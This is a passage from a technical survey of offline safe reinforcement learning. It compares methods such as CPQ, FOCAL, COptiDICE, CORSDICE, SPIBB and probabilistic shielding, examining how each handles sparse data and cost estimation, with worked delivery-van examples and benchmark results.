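| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.40 / 3.21 | 0.59 / 7.48 | −0.06 / 0.24 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

BCQ-Lag stays near recorded actions and is on average no safer than copying them. CPQ is safe on the driving tasks, but it gets less reward than the worst recorded drive. Safety on these tasks doesn't require giving up that much reward, since FISOR, a 2024 method that sorts states by feasibility, reached a reward of 0.36 at a cost of 0.25 on them. On AntVelocity, a walking task with a speed limit, CPQ had no cost but a reward of −1.01, which is below the worst recorded trajectory by about the full gap between the worst and the best.

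Part of this caution comes from CPQ's design. A CMDP limits the average cost from the start of an episode, but CPQ applies the same limit to the estimated cost of every action. If the raised cost estimates also spread to recorded actions, the reward critic stops counting future rewards, which leaves little to maximise.

CPQ also far exceeds its cost limit on many tasks, so caution about unfamiliar actions doesn't guarantee accurate cost estimates for familiar ones. Its results vary widely between studies. On the Hopper task with a speed limit and a cost limit of 10, Keswani and colleagues measured 15 times the permitted cost, while Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured zero cost in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*. This gap suggests that results depend heavily on implementation and tuning.

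### Diffusion models of the behaviour policy

Newer methods often keep the older critics but use a better model of what the drivers did, such as a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to predict random noise added to recorded actions. To generate an action, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. It can represent two separate clusters of swerves without filling the gap between them.

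Guo and colleagues train a diffusion model on the data and then use it to guide a simpler, faster policy. They train the reward critic by IQL and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[V_r^\pi(s)-\tfrac1\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large if the policy often takes actions that are improbable under the behaviour policy. Taken in this direction, the divergence favours settling on one cluster over spreading across both. If the estimated cost is well below the limit, training follows the reward gradient, and if it is well above, training reduces cost. In between, the algorithm averages the two directions after removing the parts that oppose each other.

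The divergence strongly discourages actions that no driver would take, but it discourages rare actions much less. If we treat each cluster at the crate as a single action, always swerving right has a divergence of 5.3 and always swerving left has almost none. With $\beta=1$, swerving right scores $10-5.3=4.7$ and swerving left scores 5, so the policy goes left. With $\beta=2$, swerving right scores 7.4, so the policy goes right. The choice depends on $\beta$, a tuning constant that is unrelated to the number of recorded swerves.

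Guo and colleagues also bound the true cost of the learned policy:

$$V_c^{\pi}\ \le\ V_c^{\pi_\beta}+\frac{(c_{\max}+\gamma\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}})\sqrt{2\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{dist}}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{dist}}$ is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state, and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$ measures how much more the drivers' actions would cost than the policy's own. They take the bound to mean that the policy is at least as safe as the behaviour policy, but the second term can be large. With $c_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.9$, a divergence of only 0.01 and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}=0$, it is about 14, which is more than the highest possible total cost of 10. The first term is the behaviour policy's own cost, so if the drivers break the limit, the learned policy can break it too and still satisfy the bound.

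In practice the method did much better than the bound. On four robots with speed limits, a policy that copied the data had costs of 4 to 19 times the limit, while the new policy had costs of 0 to 0.89 times the limit and rewards of 0.68 to 0.88. Staying close to such unsafe data can't explain this result, so the cost critic, which Guo and colleagues deliberately bias upwards, must be largely responsible.

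Safe Diffusion Q-learning separates the two tasks openly. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies*, use the diffusion model itself as the policy and train it to minimise

$$\mathcal L_d(\theta)-\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ Q_c^{\max}(s,a)-\kappa\big)\big].$$

The imitation loss $\mathcal L_d$ keeps actions close to the data and so deals with OOD actions. The last term penalises any estimated cost above the limit, where $Q_c^{\max}$ is the higher of two cost estimates. The term is zero below the limit, so if the critic wrongly estimates an action's cost as below the limit, the action is not penalised, however large $\lambda$ is.

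The safety theorem for this method leads to the same conclusion. It bounds the true cost by the limit plus several slack terms. Some of these shrink as $\lambda$ grows, and another disappears if the recorded states are distributed like the starting states. The remaining term is the cost critic's largest error over all states and actions, which the theorem takes as given. The theorem also assumes that the data cover everything any permitted policy might do. Sparse and missing data undermine both assumptions.

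Safe Diffusion Q-learning stayed below half of the permitted cost on all 12 benchmark tasks, with an average reward of 0.49. A much simpler method, copying only the safe trajectories, met the cost limit on 10 of the 12 tasks, with an average reward of 0.34. On CarRun, it earned a higher reward than the diffusion method, 0.96 against 0.73. The diffusion method did better on average, but selecting safe data alone provided much of the safety.

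### How critic errors reach the policy

Even with the same critic, two methods can respond very differently to its errors. Keswani and colleagues examine this step in the analysis behind FOCAL. They compare it with the weighted imitation that IQL uses, where an error of $e$ in the estimated advantage of an action multiplies its weight by $\exp(\beta e)$. If the errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average weight is too large by a factor of

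$$\exp\!\left(\tfrac12\beta^2\sigma^2\right).$$

This factor is 1.65 when $\beta\sigma=1$ and 7.4 when $\beta\sigma=2$. The same doubling of $\sigma$ makes the variance of the policy update more than 600 times as large. Errors tend to be largest where records are fewest, so a few lucky records can dominate the update. Programmers usually cap the weights to prevent this, but then all actions that reach the cap get the same weight.

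FOCAL avoids the exponential. Its actor is a generative model like BCQ's, which reproduces a recorded action $a$ as $\hat a$ and minimises one of two losses:

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_r\hat Q_r(s,\hat a)\quad\text{in feasible states},\qquad \|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda_h\hat Q_h(s,\hat a)\quad\text{in infeasible ones}.$$

The squared distance keeps the action near the recorded one, and the critic shifts it slightly towards more reward or a smaller future violation. The hazard critic $\hat Q_h$ estimates that violation. The bound on the variance of FOCAL's update is proportional to the variance of the critic's error, so doubling the error's standard deviation $\sigma$ only quadruples the bound. When Keswani and colleagues put capped exponential weights back into FOCAL on two tasks, its cost fluctuated more and rose above the limit several times during training, while the normal version's cost stayed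 below the limit.

When deployed, FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions, discards those that the hazard critic classifies as infeasible, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. It draws candidates from a narrower range when a violation seems near. It met the cost limit on all 26 tasks, but the test averaged cost over whole episodes and did not require every step to be safe.

A steadier update makes the policy follow the critic more smoothly, but it doesn't correct the critic's errors. FOCAL trains its hazard critic only on recorded actions, as in IQL, and rates a state roughly by its least dangerous recorded action. One lucky record can therefore make a dangerous state look safer than it is. On three tasks, Keswani and colleagues found that the critic had classed the chosen action as feasible in 12.5 to 25.7 per cent of the steps that came before a violation in the same episode.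 Some of these actions may have been safe, with a later mistake causing the violation. The critic also rejected between 9 and 32 per cent of safe steps across five tasks.

They also trained FOCAL and FISOR on random subsets of the trajectories. This comes closer to testing interpolation error because it reduces the amount of data without changing the kind of behavior recorded. When the methods were trained on a quarter of the data instead of the full dataset, FOCAL's cost on DroneCircle rose from 0 to 0.53 times the limit, and FISOR's cost on AntRun rose from 0.03 to 0.67. Both methods still met the limit on all four tasks, but in these two cases training on less data brought the cost closer to it.

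### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

The best argument for staying near the data comes from an experiment that trained agents on wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) took standard robot datasets and replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents in total, using five algorithms, including CQL and IQL. On Hopper, agents trained on wrong rewards often performed far better than the policy that collected the data. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

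Li, Misra and colleagues attribute the result to pessimism. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves an implicit CMDP in which leaving the data's support has a cost of 1, staying inside has a cost of 0, and the cost limit is 0. The learner therefore tries to remain among recorded states in the long run. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings come from robots that stayed up, and a policy remains in the data by not falling. Copying recorded actions doesn't give the same protection, because a recorded action can still lead, a few steps later, to the point where a recording ended.

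Training on a wrong reward can produce good performance only if the data are biased so that nearly every policy within their support is a good one. Recordings that stop at failure can create this bias, as can expert data. When Li, Misra and colleagues used data from many different policies, there were many ways to stay within the support, and wrong rewards generally led to worse results than true ones. On HalfCheetah, where every recording has the same length, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying. Results also depend on the algorithm. With wrong rewards, CQL failed almost completely on a two-legged walking robot, while two provably pessimistic algorithms did much better.

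If the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will with high probability visit only safe states. The drivers who produced the data need not have been safe, because an engineer can delete the unsafe states afterwards. Li, Misra and colleagues tried this on a safety benchmark by deleting every step with a cost and then running ordinary pessimistic algorithms. Their results, which they call preliminary, were comparable to those of the best specialised method for each task, and costs were generally low except on tasks that involved moving in a circle.

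Deleting costly steps is sound if the state and action determine the cost. If the cost also depends on chance, deleting them can create interpolation error where there was none. Suppose a log holds 1,000 passages through a narrow gateway, of which 200 scraped the van, and each record includes the cost of that passage. The full log gives a good estimate of the risk of scraping, 0.2. After filtering, 800 clean passages remain, so the data still cover the gateway well, but the estimated risk is 0.

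## Which methods make cost estimates cautious where data are sparse?

Four passages through a gateway without a safety violation give the same estimated cost, zero, as 400 do, but they are much weaker evidence of safety. A method that guards against interpolation error has to treat the two cases differently. It can raise the estimated cost where data are sparse, fall back on what the drivers in the dataset did there, or forbid the action.

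These methods can be tested on the delivery depot, where 20 gateways each have four recorded passages and a true scrape rate of 0.2. The wide gate has 1,000 recorded passages, 50 of which ended in a scrape. With a limit of 0.1 scrapes per delivery, the van should use the wide gate, but choosing the lowest plain average would send it through a gateway with no recorded scrapes.

### Reweighting the records

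COptiDICE, the method of Lee and colleagues, does not score actions with an ordinary critic. It works with the share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be that share for a new policy, with later steps discounted, and let $d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)$ be the pair's share of the records. The method estimates the ratio

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)}.$$

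If fast motorway driving makes up 10 per cent of the records and would take up 30 per cent of the new policy's time, $w$ is 3. The average of $w(s,a)\,c(s,a)$ over all records then estimates the new policy's cost per step.

COptiDICE searches for the best shares directly:

$$\max_{d\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{d}[r]-\alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d^{\mathcal D})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{d}[c]\le\kappa.$$

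The divergence $D_f$ grows as the shares move away from the data, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. A further constraint ensures that some policy could produce these shares, by requiring the policy to arrive in each state as often as it acts there. In this version, $\kappa$ limits the average cost per step instead of the total cost.

Lee and colleagues derive a formula for the best ratio. With the squared penalty that they used for small problems, it is

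$$w(s,a)=\max\left(0,\ 1+\frac{e(s,a)}{\alpha}\right),\qquad e(s,a)=r-\lambda c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s).$$

Here $\nu$ is a learned value for each state, and $e$ is the amount by which an action's value, minus a penalty for its cost, exceeds $\nu$. An action with $e=0$ keeps its share in the recorded data. The share doubles at $e=\alpha$ and falls to zero when $e\le-\alpha$.

A single convex minimisation over $\nu$ and $\lambda$ replaces the separate training of actor, critic and multiplier. Every term in it is an average over recorded steps, so no untried action enters the calculation. If the data don't cover part of the environment, the method solves a smaller problem that includes only the recorded state-action pairs. This removes the main way extrapolation error spreads, but the estimated cost can still be too low if a few recorded steps happened to turn out well.

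To allow for this, the full version of COptiDICE replaces the estimate with an upper bound. It reweights the records to make the policy look as costly as possible:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,d^{\mathcal D})\le\epsilon.$$

The new weights $\tilde p$ must also satisfy the constraint on arrivals. In the solution, a record's weight grows exponentially with the cost of its step and of what follows, scaled by $w$. Training then repeats four steps:

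1. Update the state values $\nu$ for the reward $r-\lambda c$, which also updates the ratios $w$.
2. Reweight the records to find the upper bound on cost.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the bound is above the limit, and lower it if the bound is below.
4. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by $w$.

A budget $\epsilon$ of zero gives the plain estimate, and a larger budget gives a higher, more cautious bound. Lee and colleagues took the idea from CoinDICE, an earlier method for computing confidence intervals. CoinDICE gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound in large samples if $\epsilon=3.84/N$ for $N$ records, so the margin grows as records become fewer. At the wide gate, that budget raises the estimate from 0.05 to 0.07. With only 100 passages and five scrapes, it would raise the same estimate to 0.12.

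CoinDICE's guarantee does not apply to COptiDICE, because COptiDICE keeps $w$ fixed while it reweights the records, whereas CoinDICE recomputes the ratio for each reweighting. Lee and colleagues treat $\epsilon$ as a setting to tune. The neural-network version also has a slightly smaller margin, because it computes the bound from batches of about 1,000 records and takes the logarithm of a batch average, which is on average lower than the logarithm of the full average. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that batches introduce a bias but report that the approximation worked well in practice.

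### Results on control tasks

Lee and colleagues tested COptiDICE on random problems, where the full version kept to its cost limit far better than the plain one, and on four simulated machines from the Real-World RL suite. The tasks for these machines were to swing up a pole on a moving cart and to make a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Each step had a cost of 1 if it broke a constraint on the cart's position, the walker's joint speeds or the other two robots' joint angles. The limit on the average cost per step was 0.1 for the cart and the walker and 0.3 for the other two.

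The data came from agents trained online under various cost limits. Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes for each of the two simpler tasks and 5,000 for the others, with 80 per cent of them within the limit. The other 20 per cent earned more reward at a higher cost, so a learner could increase its reward by behaving unsafely.

Policies that copied the data generally met the cost limit but earned little reward. CRR, an offline method without a cost limit, earned much more but did not reliably stay safe. A version of CRR with a Lagrange multiplier had lower costs than copying on the three walking tasks, but clearly lower rewards. Plain COptiDICE often broke the limit. The full version of COptiDICE was less likely to break it than the other methods and earned much more reward than copying, and larger budgets made it more cautious. On the walker, it also did better than the others as the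 share of safe data fell.

These results support adding a margin to the cost estimate. They are weaker evidence about rare accidents, because each average covers only five runs and the cost depends on the robot's position or movement. A joint that exceeds its permitted angle incurs the cost every time, so the data contain no dangerous actions that happened to incur no cost.

### When the visit ratios are wrong

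An upper bound on $w\,c$ is useful only if $w$ describes where the policy will actually go. Later methods in the same family gained reward on large problems by simplifying the training of $\nu$. They hold the next state's value $\nu(s')$ fixed during each update, much as ordinary critic training holds its target fixed. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this shortcut, called a semi-gradient, changes what the ratio means. In the version they analyse, the ratio satisfies

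$$\sum_a w(s,a)\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=1$$

in every state. It is therefore the ratio $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$, which compares the two policies' choices within a state but ignores how often each policy gets there.

Suppose that one recorded step in 100 is on an icy road and has a cost of 1, while all other steps cost nothing. A new policy turns onto that road at every opportunity and spends half its time there, but on the ice it drives exactly as the recorded drivers did. The ratio of action probabilities on the ice is therefore 1, so the estimated cost per step is 0.01, while the true cost is 0.5. More records of the icy road would not correct the estimate, because the error comes from the formula.

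Kim and colleagues found that adding a cost limit to the semi-gradient version failed completely for this reason. The original COptiDICE does not use the shortcut, so the finding does not invalidate its estimates. However, a change meant to improve the optimiser can alter what the cost estimate measures, so the estimate needs to be checked after such a change.

Their fix, CORSDICE, keeps the semi-gradient for choosing actions and solves a second optimisation problem for $w(s)$, the ratio of the two policies' visits to each state. The product of the two ratios again gives a valid cost estimate. In a test on simulated robots, the typical error in estimated returns fell from 90.6 to 20.7 on Hopper, from 87.6 to 26.4 on HalfCheetah and from 111.6 to 9.2 on Walker2d. The test measured rewards, but the method estimates costs with the same average.

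Kim and colleagues then compared methods on all 38 tasks in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. Each table cell gives the scaled reward, then the cost divided by its limit.

| Average over tasks | Copying everything | Copying safe trajectories | COptiDICE | CORSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 0.47 / 2.36 | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 1.78 | 0.40 / 0.71 |
| BulletGym | 0.69 / 1.35 | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.59 / 1.47 | 0.54 / 0.77 |
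| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.56 / 1.41 | 0.45 / 0.18 | 0.73 / 1.58 | 0.62 / 0.85 |

COptiDICE's average cost exceeded the limit in every group, and in two groups it was less safe than imitating the whole dataset. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) also describes it as struggling on recent benchmarks. CORSDICE met the limit on all 38 tasks, although it sets $\lambda$ from its plain cost estimate rather than an upper bound. Accurate ratios seem to have mattered more here than a deliberate margin, though the two methods also differ in how they choose actions. On four tasks CORSDICE's cost was more than 95 per cent of the limit, so a slightly larger error would have caused a violation.

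### Raising recorded costs in sparse regions

Cho and Sun wanted the caution of COptiDICE's upper bound without its extra optimisation problem. In a table, they multiply the cost of each state-action pair by

$$1+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of records and $\alpha$ is a setting unrelated to the $\alpha$ in COptiDICE. With $\alpha=1$, a pair with four records has its cost raised by half, and one with 100 records by a tenth. The factor depends only on the dataset, so a programmer can compute it once before training.

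Counts are of little use when states are continuous, because exact states rarely repeat. Cho and Sun therefore group the recorded states by k-means clustering, which places each record in the cluster with the nearest centre. They score each cluster by the average squared distance of its records from the centre, standardise the scores, and convert them into multipliers of at least 1. Before this minimum is applied, a score one standard deviation higher makes the multiplier about 2.7 times as large. They then multiply each recorded cost by its cluster's multiplier and train an ordinary constrained algorithm on the altered data.

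The clustered version's sparsity score measures how spread out the records are rather than how many there are. Five records close together get a low score, while thousands spread over a wide range of speeds may get a high one. The clustered version also ignores actions. All 1,000 drivers who met the crate were in the same state, so the five swerves to the right get the same multiplier as the 995 to the left. Cho and Sun justify leaving actions out by citing research on exploration, where counting them brought little benefit. That argument does not apply to a state where one action is safe and another is not.

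Their first piece of evidence is the error map, which they made by subtracting plain COptiDICE's cost estimates from the true costs for two dataset sizes. The errors were largest at rarely visited state-action pairs. This supports using visit counts to predict where estimates are poor, but it does not show that multiplying the costs corrects the estimates.

They then trained policies on random problems with a cost limit of 0.1, using 10 random seeds and two kinds of data, one with costs within the limit and one with costs above it. Their method and full COptiDICE both met the limit consistently, even with few trajectories, and earned similar rewards. Ten seeds is a small sample compared with the 10,000 problems Lee and colleagues used, especially for detecting failures that occur only in unlucky datasets.

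Cho and Sun report only one continuous test, CartPole, although they mention selecting four environments. The cart has to keep its pole upright and stay within a permitted region. For comparison, they also multiplied all costs by one constant, tuned by trial and error until the policy stayed within the limit. The sparsity method met the limit with a higher return than this uniform penalty. This suggests that caution reduces return less when it is concentrated in sparse regions. However, one task with four state variables is not enough to establish that k-means works for a robot with dozens of sensors or a controller that takes camera images as input.

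### Four passages without a scrape

Multiplying costs does not directly raise the estimate for a gateway with four clean passages, because their recorded cost is zero. The multiplier makes a difference only after an accident, when the plain estimate is already high. One scrape in four passages gives 0.25, well above the limit of 0.1. Multiplying can still help if a gateway leads to a yard with recorded scrapes, because bootstrapping carries the yard's raised costs back to the gateway.

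Cho and Sun derived their factor from a count-based term that other offline methods subtract from estimated rewards. The direct equivalent for costs would be to add the term to the estimated cost. With a term of $0.5/\sqrt n$, a gateway with four clean passages has an estimated cost of $0.5/\sqrt4=0.25$, which exceeds the limit.

COptiDICE's reweighting fails in the same way as the multiplier. If a policy uses only the clean gateway, $w$ is zero for every passage through another gate, and the cost $c$ is zero for every passage through the clean one. Every product $w\,c$ is then zero, so no reweighting can make the average positive. In practice, the penalty for leaving the data may cause the policy to keep sending some deliveries through other gates, but the clean gateway still adds nothing to the bound. The table compares the resulting estimates, with the reweighting budget set at $3.84/N$.

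| Cost estimate | Gateway, 0 scrapes in 4 passages | Wide gate, 50 scrapes in 1,000 passages | Gate with the lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 0.050 | gateway |
| Multiplied by $1+0.5/\sqrt n$ | 0 | 0.051 | gateway |
| Reweighted records | 0 | 0.070 | gateway |
| Plus $0.5/\sqrt n$ | 0.25 | 0.066 | wide gate |

The two designs that fail to protect the van raise the estimated cost of the wide gate but leave that of the lucky gateway at zero, which increases the incentive to choose the lucky gateway.

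The added penalty does not guarantee safety either. After 25 passages without a scrape, it falls to 0.1, which is equal to the limit. If all 20 gateways had 25 records each, there would be about a 7 per cent chance that at least one had a clean record despite its true scrape rate of 0.2. A larger penalty would lower that chance but would also exclude more safe actions.

Penalties added at each step can use up the cost limit over a long journey, even if no harm occurs. With 100 records of each action, the penalty is 0.05 per step, which adds up to 5 over an indefinite journey at a discount factor of 0.99. If the limit on total cost were 10, a harmless policy would use half of it. Multiplication avoids this problem because it leaves a cost of zero at zero. For the same reason, it does not correct estimates that are zero only because of lucky records.

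Neither form reliably detects a safety threshold that falls between recorded speeds. On the bend where tyres lose grip above 65 km/h, suppose the critic estimates zero cost at 66 km/h, as it does at 64 km/h, and there are 400 records nearby. Leaving the road has a cost of 100, so the equivalent penalty is $50/\sqrt{400}=2.5$, far below the limit of 20. Counting only records at exactly 66 km/h would exclude that speed, along with every safe speed that no driver happened to use.

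### Copying the drivers where records are few

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method that keeps the behaviour policy's probabilities for actions with too few records. Lee and colleagues built C-SPIBB from this method. An engineer chooses a threshold $N_\wedge$, and for every state-action pair with fewer records than that, the new policy takes the action with the same probability as the behaviour policy. In each state, the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among the actions that meet the threshold.

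At the crate, with a threshold of 10, the policy steers right in 0.5 per cent of cases, as the drivers did, and left in the rest. Its expected cost is therefore 0.05, compared with 10 for a policy that always steers right. At the depot, SPIBB sends 7.4 per cent of deliveries through the gateways and the rest through the wide gate, so the true rate is about 0.06 scrapes per delivery. The method does not require detecting that the clean records were due to luck.

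But SPIBB is only as safe as the drivers when it copies them. If the depot had no wide gate, every gateway would fall below the threshold, and SPIBB would reproduce the drivers' rate of 0.2.

The guarantee that Laroche and colleagues prove is relative in the same way. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's expected return falls short of the behaviour policy's by at most

$$\zeta=4\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N_\wedge}}\cdot\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}-\big(\text{estimated improvement}\big),\qquad L=(|S|+1)\log 2+\log\frac{|S||A|}{\delta}.$$

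$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The theorem assumes that both numbers are finite and that the data came from a behaviour policy known to the learner. It gives no guarantee about a separate cost limit.

The slack $\zeta$ is very large at practical thresholds. With 50 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, a maximum return of 1, 95 per cent confidence and a threshold of 10, the first term is about 236, although no policy can lose more than 1. Under the older result on which Laroche and colleagues build, reducing the slack to 0.1 would take about 14 million records of every state-action pair. The theorem therefore explains why copying should help but gives no useful guarantee for a policy trained with a threshold of 10.

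The case for SPIBB rests mainly on experiments. Laroche and colleagues tested it in a grid of 25 cells, where an agent moved in its chosen direction only 75 per cent of the time. They generated 100,000 datasets and measured the average return in the worst 1 per cent of runs. Ordinary planning from the recorded frequencies sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because the behaviour policy took some actions so rarely that they had only one or two records, and the planner relied on their lucky outcomes. SPIBB's return stayed close to or above the behaviour policy's, except for slight failures with low thresholds and only 10 trajectories.

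In the same experiment, a rival method was too cautious. It chose the policy with the best worst-case return over all environments consistent with the data. That policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were densest and the estimates most certain, instead of moving toward the goal.

SPIBB's advantage also depends on how good the behaviour policy is. On random problems with a poor behaviour policy, ordinary planning easily improved on that policy, and SPIBB was too conservative when there was little data. With a very good behaviour policy, only SPIBB avoided serious losses in the worst 1 per cent of runs. A variant that can take rare actions less often than the behaviour policy, but never more often, usually did better than SPIBB, though it loses the guarantee.

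Laroche and colleagues extended SPIBB to neural networks by replacing exact counts with a sum over nearby records of the same action, weighting closer records more heavily. They tested it on a simulated helicopter with datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 steps. Ordinary deep Q-learning did much worse than the behaviour policy. SPIBB improved average returns at every threshold from 1 upwards, and from a threshold of 8 it also improved the worst 10 per cent of runs. The distance that counts as "nearby" suited this task, but choosing it for camera images would be much harder.

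### Barring actions that might be unsafe

A *shield* is a rule that removes dangerous actions from a policy's choices. Earlier shields generally required a reliable model of every risk. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a shield from a fixed dataset and combines it with SPIBB.

Their method starts by putting an interval around the estimated probability of each possible transition. For an action with $n$ records, the interval extends on either side by

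$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_T)}{2n}}.$$

The method divides the overall permitted risk of error by the number of transitions to get the risk for each interval, $\delta_T$, so that all the intervals hold at once with the chosen confidence. An engineer then specifies which states are unsafe and which are targets. For each action, the method calculates the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst transition probabilities within the intervals and the best available behaviour afterwards. The shield allows the action only if that probability is above $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the permitted risk.

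The depot has 21 gates with two outcomes each. With 90 per cent overall confidence and the recorded fractions as estimates, the upper end of the interval for the scrape probability is 0.92 for a gateway with four clean passages and 0.108 for the wide gate. If $\theta$ is 0.2, the shield bars the gateways and allows the wide gate.

The shield succeeds where reweighting fails because it uses the engineer's knowledge as well as the recorded costs. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. The engineer's list of possible transitions includes a scrape even if no recorded passage through the gateway had one. If the engineer left it off, the shield would give a scrape zero probability, and the clean record would again look like proof that the gateway is safe.

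Combining the shield with SPIBB also removes the need for safe drivers. The method first corrects the behaviour policy by moving all probability from barred actions to the allowed ones, divided equally among them. SPIBB then copies this corrected policy where there are few records. With $\theta=0.2$, no deliveries use the gateways, and the true rate falls from about 0.06 to 0.05.

Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with at least the chosen confidence, the shield allows only actions that meet the risk threshold in the real environment. The proof requires known unsafe and target states, a list of possible transitions and at least one allowed action in every state. The last condition can easily fail. If $\theta$ were 0.1, the shield would also block the wide gate, because its estimated risk of 0.108 is above the threshold, even though its true risk is 0.05. When no action meets the threshold,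 the method selects the action closest to it and any others nearly as good. It would still select the wide gate here, but without the guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only the risk from each decision onward, not the risks already taken, so the risk over a whole journey can exceed the threshold. Suppose a van makes five successive decisions, each offering a risk-free action and a more rewarding one with a 15 per cent chance of a crash. With $\theta=0.2$, the shield allows the risky action every time, because the van could take only risk-free actions afterwards. A policy that takes the risky action all five times has a 56 per cent chance of crashing.

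Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four problems: random problems with traps, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a maze with two moving ghosts. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. When data were scarce, shielding improved average returns and the worst 1 per cent of runs, and the advantage shrank as datasets grew. In the maze, which was the largest problem at 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

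Shielding sometimes led to inaction. With few records of the frozen lake, shielded policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. In some problems the shielded copy of the behaviour policy also got worse as data increased, because narrower intervals let more actions pass the fixed threshold. The evidence on safety is indirect, because Galesloot and colleagues inferred safety mostly from returns, using the fact that unsafe states gave negative rewards. A negative average return proves that a policy sometimes enters unsafe states, but a policy with a positive average may enter them too.

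*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates this kind of shield as new data arrive. Updating could relax a needlessly strict shield, but collecting the data may require trying actions that the current shield blocks.

Brahmanage and Kumar rule out actions in problems too large for a table of intervals. They train a critic to estimate the lowest future cost achievable after each action, and allow the action if the estimate is within the remaining cost budget. If the critic is exact, every policy restricted to allowed actions meets the limit on expected cost. Across the 38 benchmark tasks, costs averaged 0.57 times the limit in SafetyGym, 0.67 in BulletGym and 0.81 in MetaDrive. But they train the critic with a cost version of IQL, which leans towards the lowest-cost recorded action and doesn't account for the number of records. After four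 recorded passages through the gateway without any cost, the critic would estimate the gateway's cost as zero, and the method would allow the van to drive through.

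## Can one uncertainty estimate guard against both errors?

The data contain five lucky records of swerving right at the crate and none of driving straight on. One penalty could guard against both errors if it were moderate where records are few and large where there are none. The count-based cost penalty at the depot was a simple example. Researchers can prove what such a penalty achieves when the problem is small enough to store in a table, but computing a reliable one for a neural network is much harder.

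### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, consider tasks that last $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step $h$ it computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{\big(\hat{\mathcal B}_h\hat V_{h+1}\big)(s,a)-\Gamma_h(s,a),\ H-h+1\Big\}^{+}.$$

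Here $\hat{\mathcal B}_h\hat V_{h+1}$ is the usual Bellman target estimated from the records, and $\Gamma_h$ is the penalty. The upper limit $H-h+1$ is the largest total reward possible over the remaining steps, and the plus sign replaces negative results with 0. The policy takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, and that value becomes $\hat V_h$, which is used to compute the target for step $h-1$.

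The penalty has to be a valid error bound. With probability at least $1-\xi$, the estimated target must lie within $\Gamma_h$ of the true one for every state, action and step at once. Jin and colleagues prove that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\ \le\ 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The average is over the states and actions of the best policy, so the data need to cover only what that policy does. Thin data elsewhere do no harm, because the penalty cancels the advantage of actions that look good by luck. A loss remains where data are thin along the best policy's path, and Jin and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case for problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

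A common measure of coverage is the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. At the crate, this ratio is about 1 for a policy that always swerves left, 200 if it always swerves right, and infinite if it drives straight on. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) points out that when the target policy's ratio is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. A larger log from the same drivers can make up for a ratio of 200, but not an infinite one.

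For a cost between 0 and 1 per step, the penalty changes sign:

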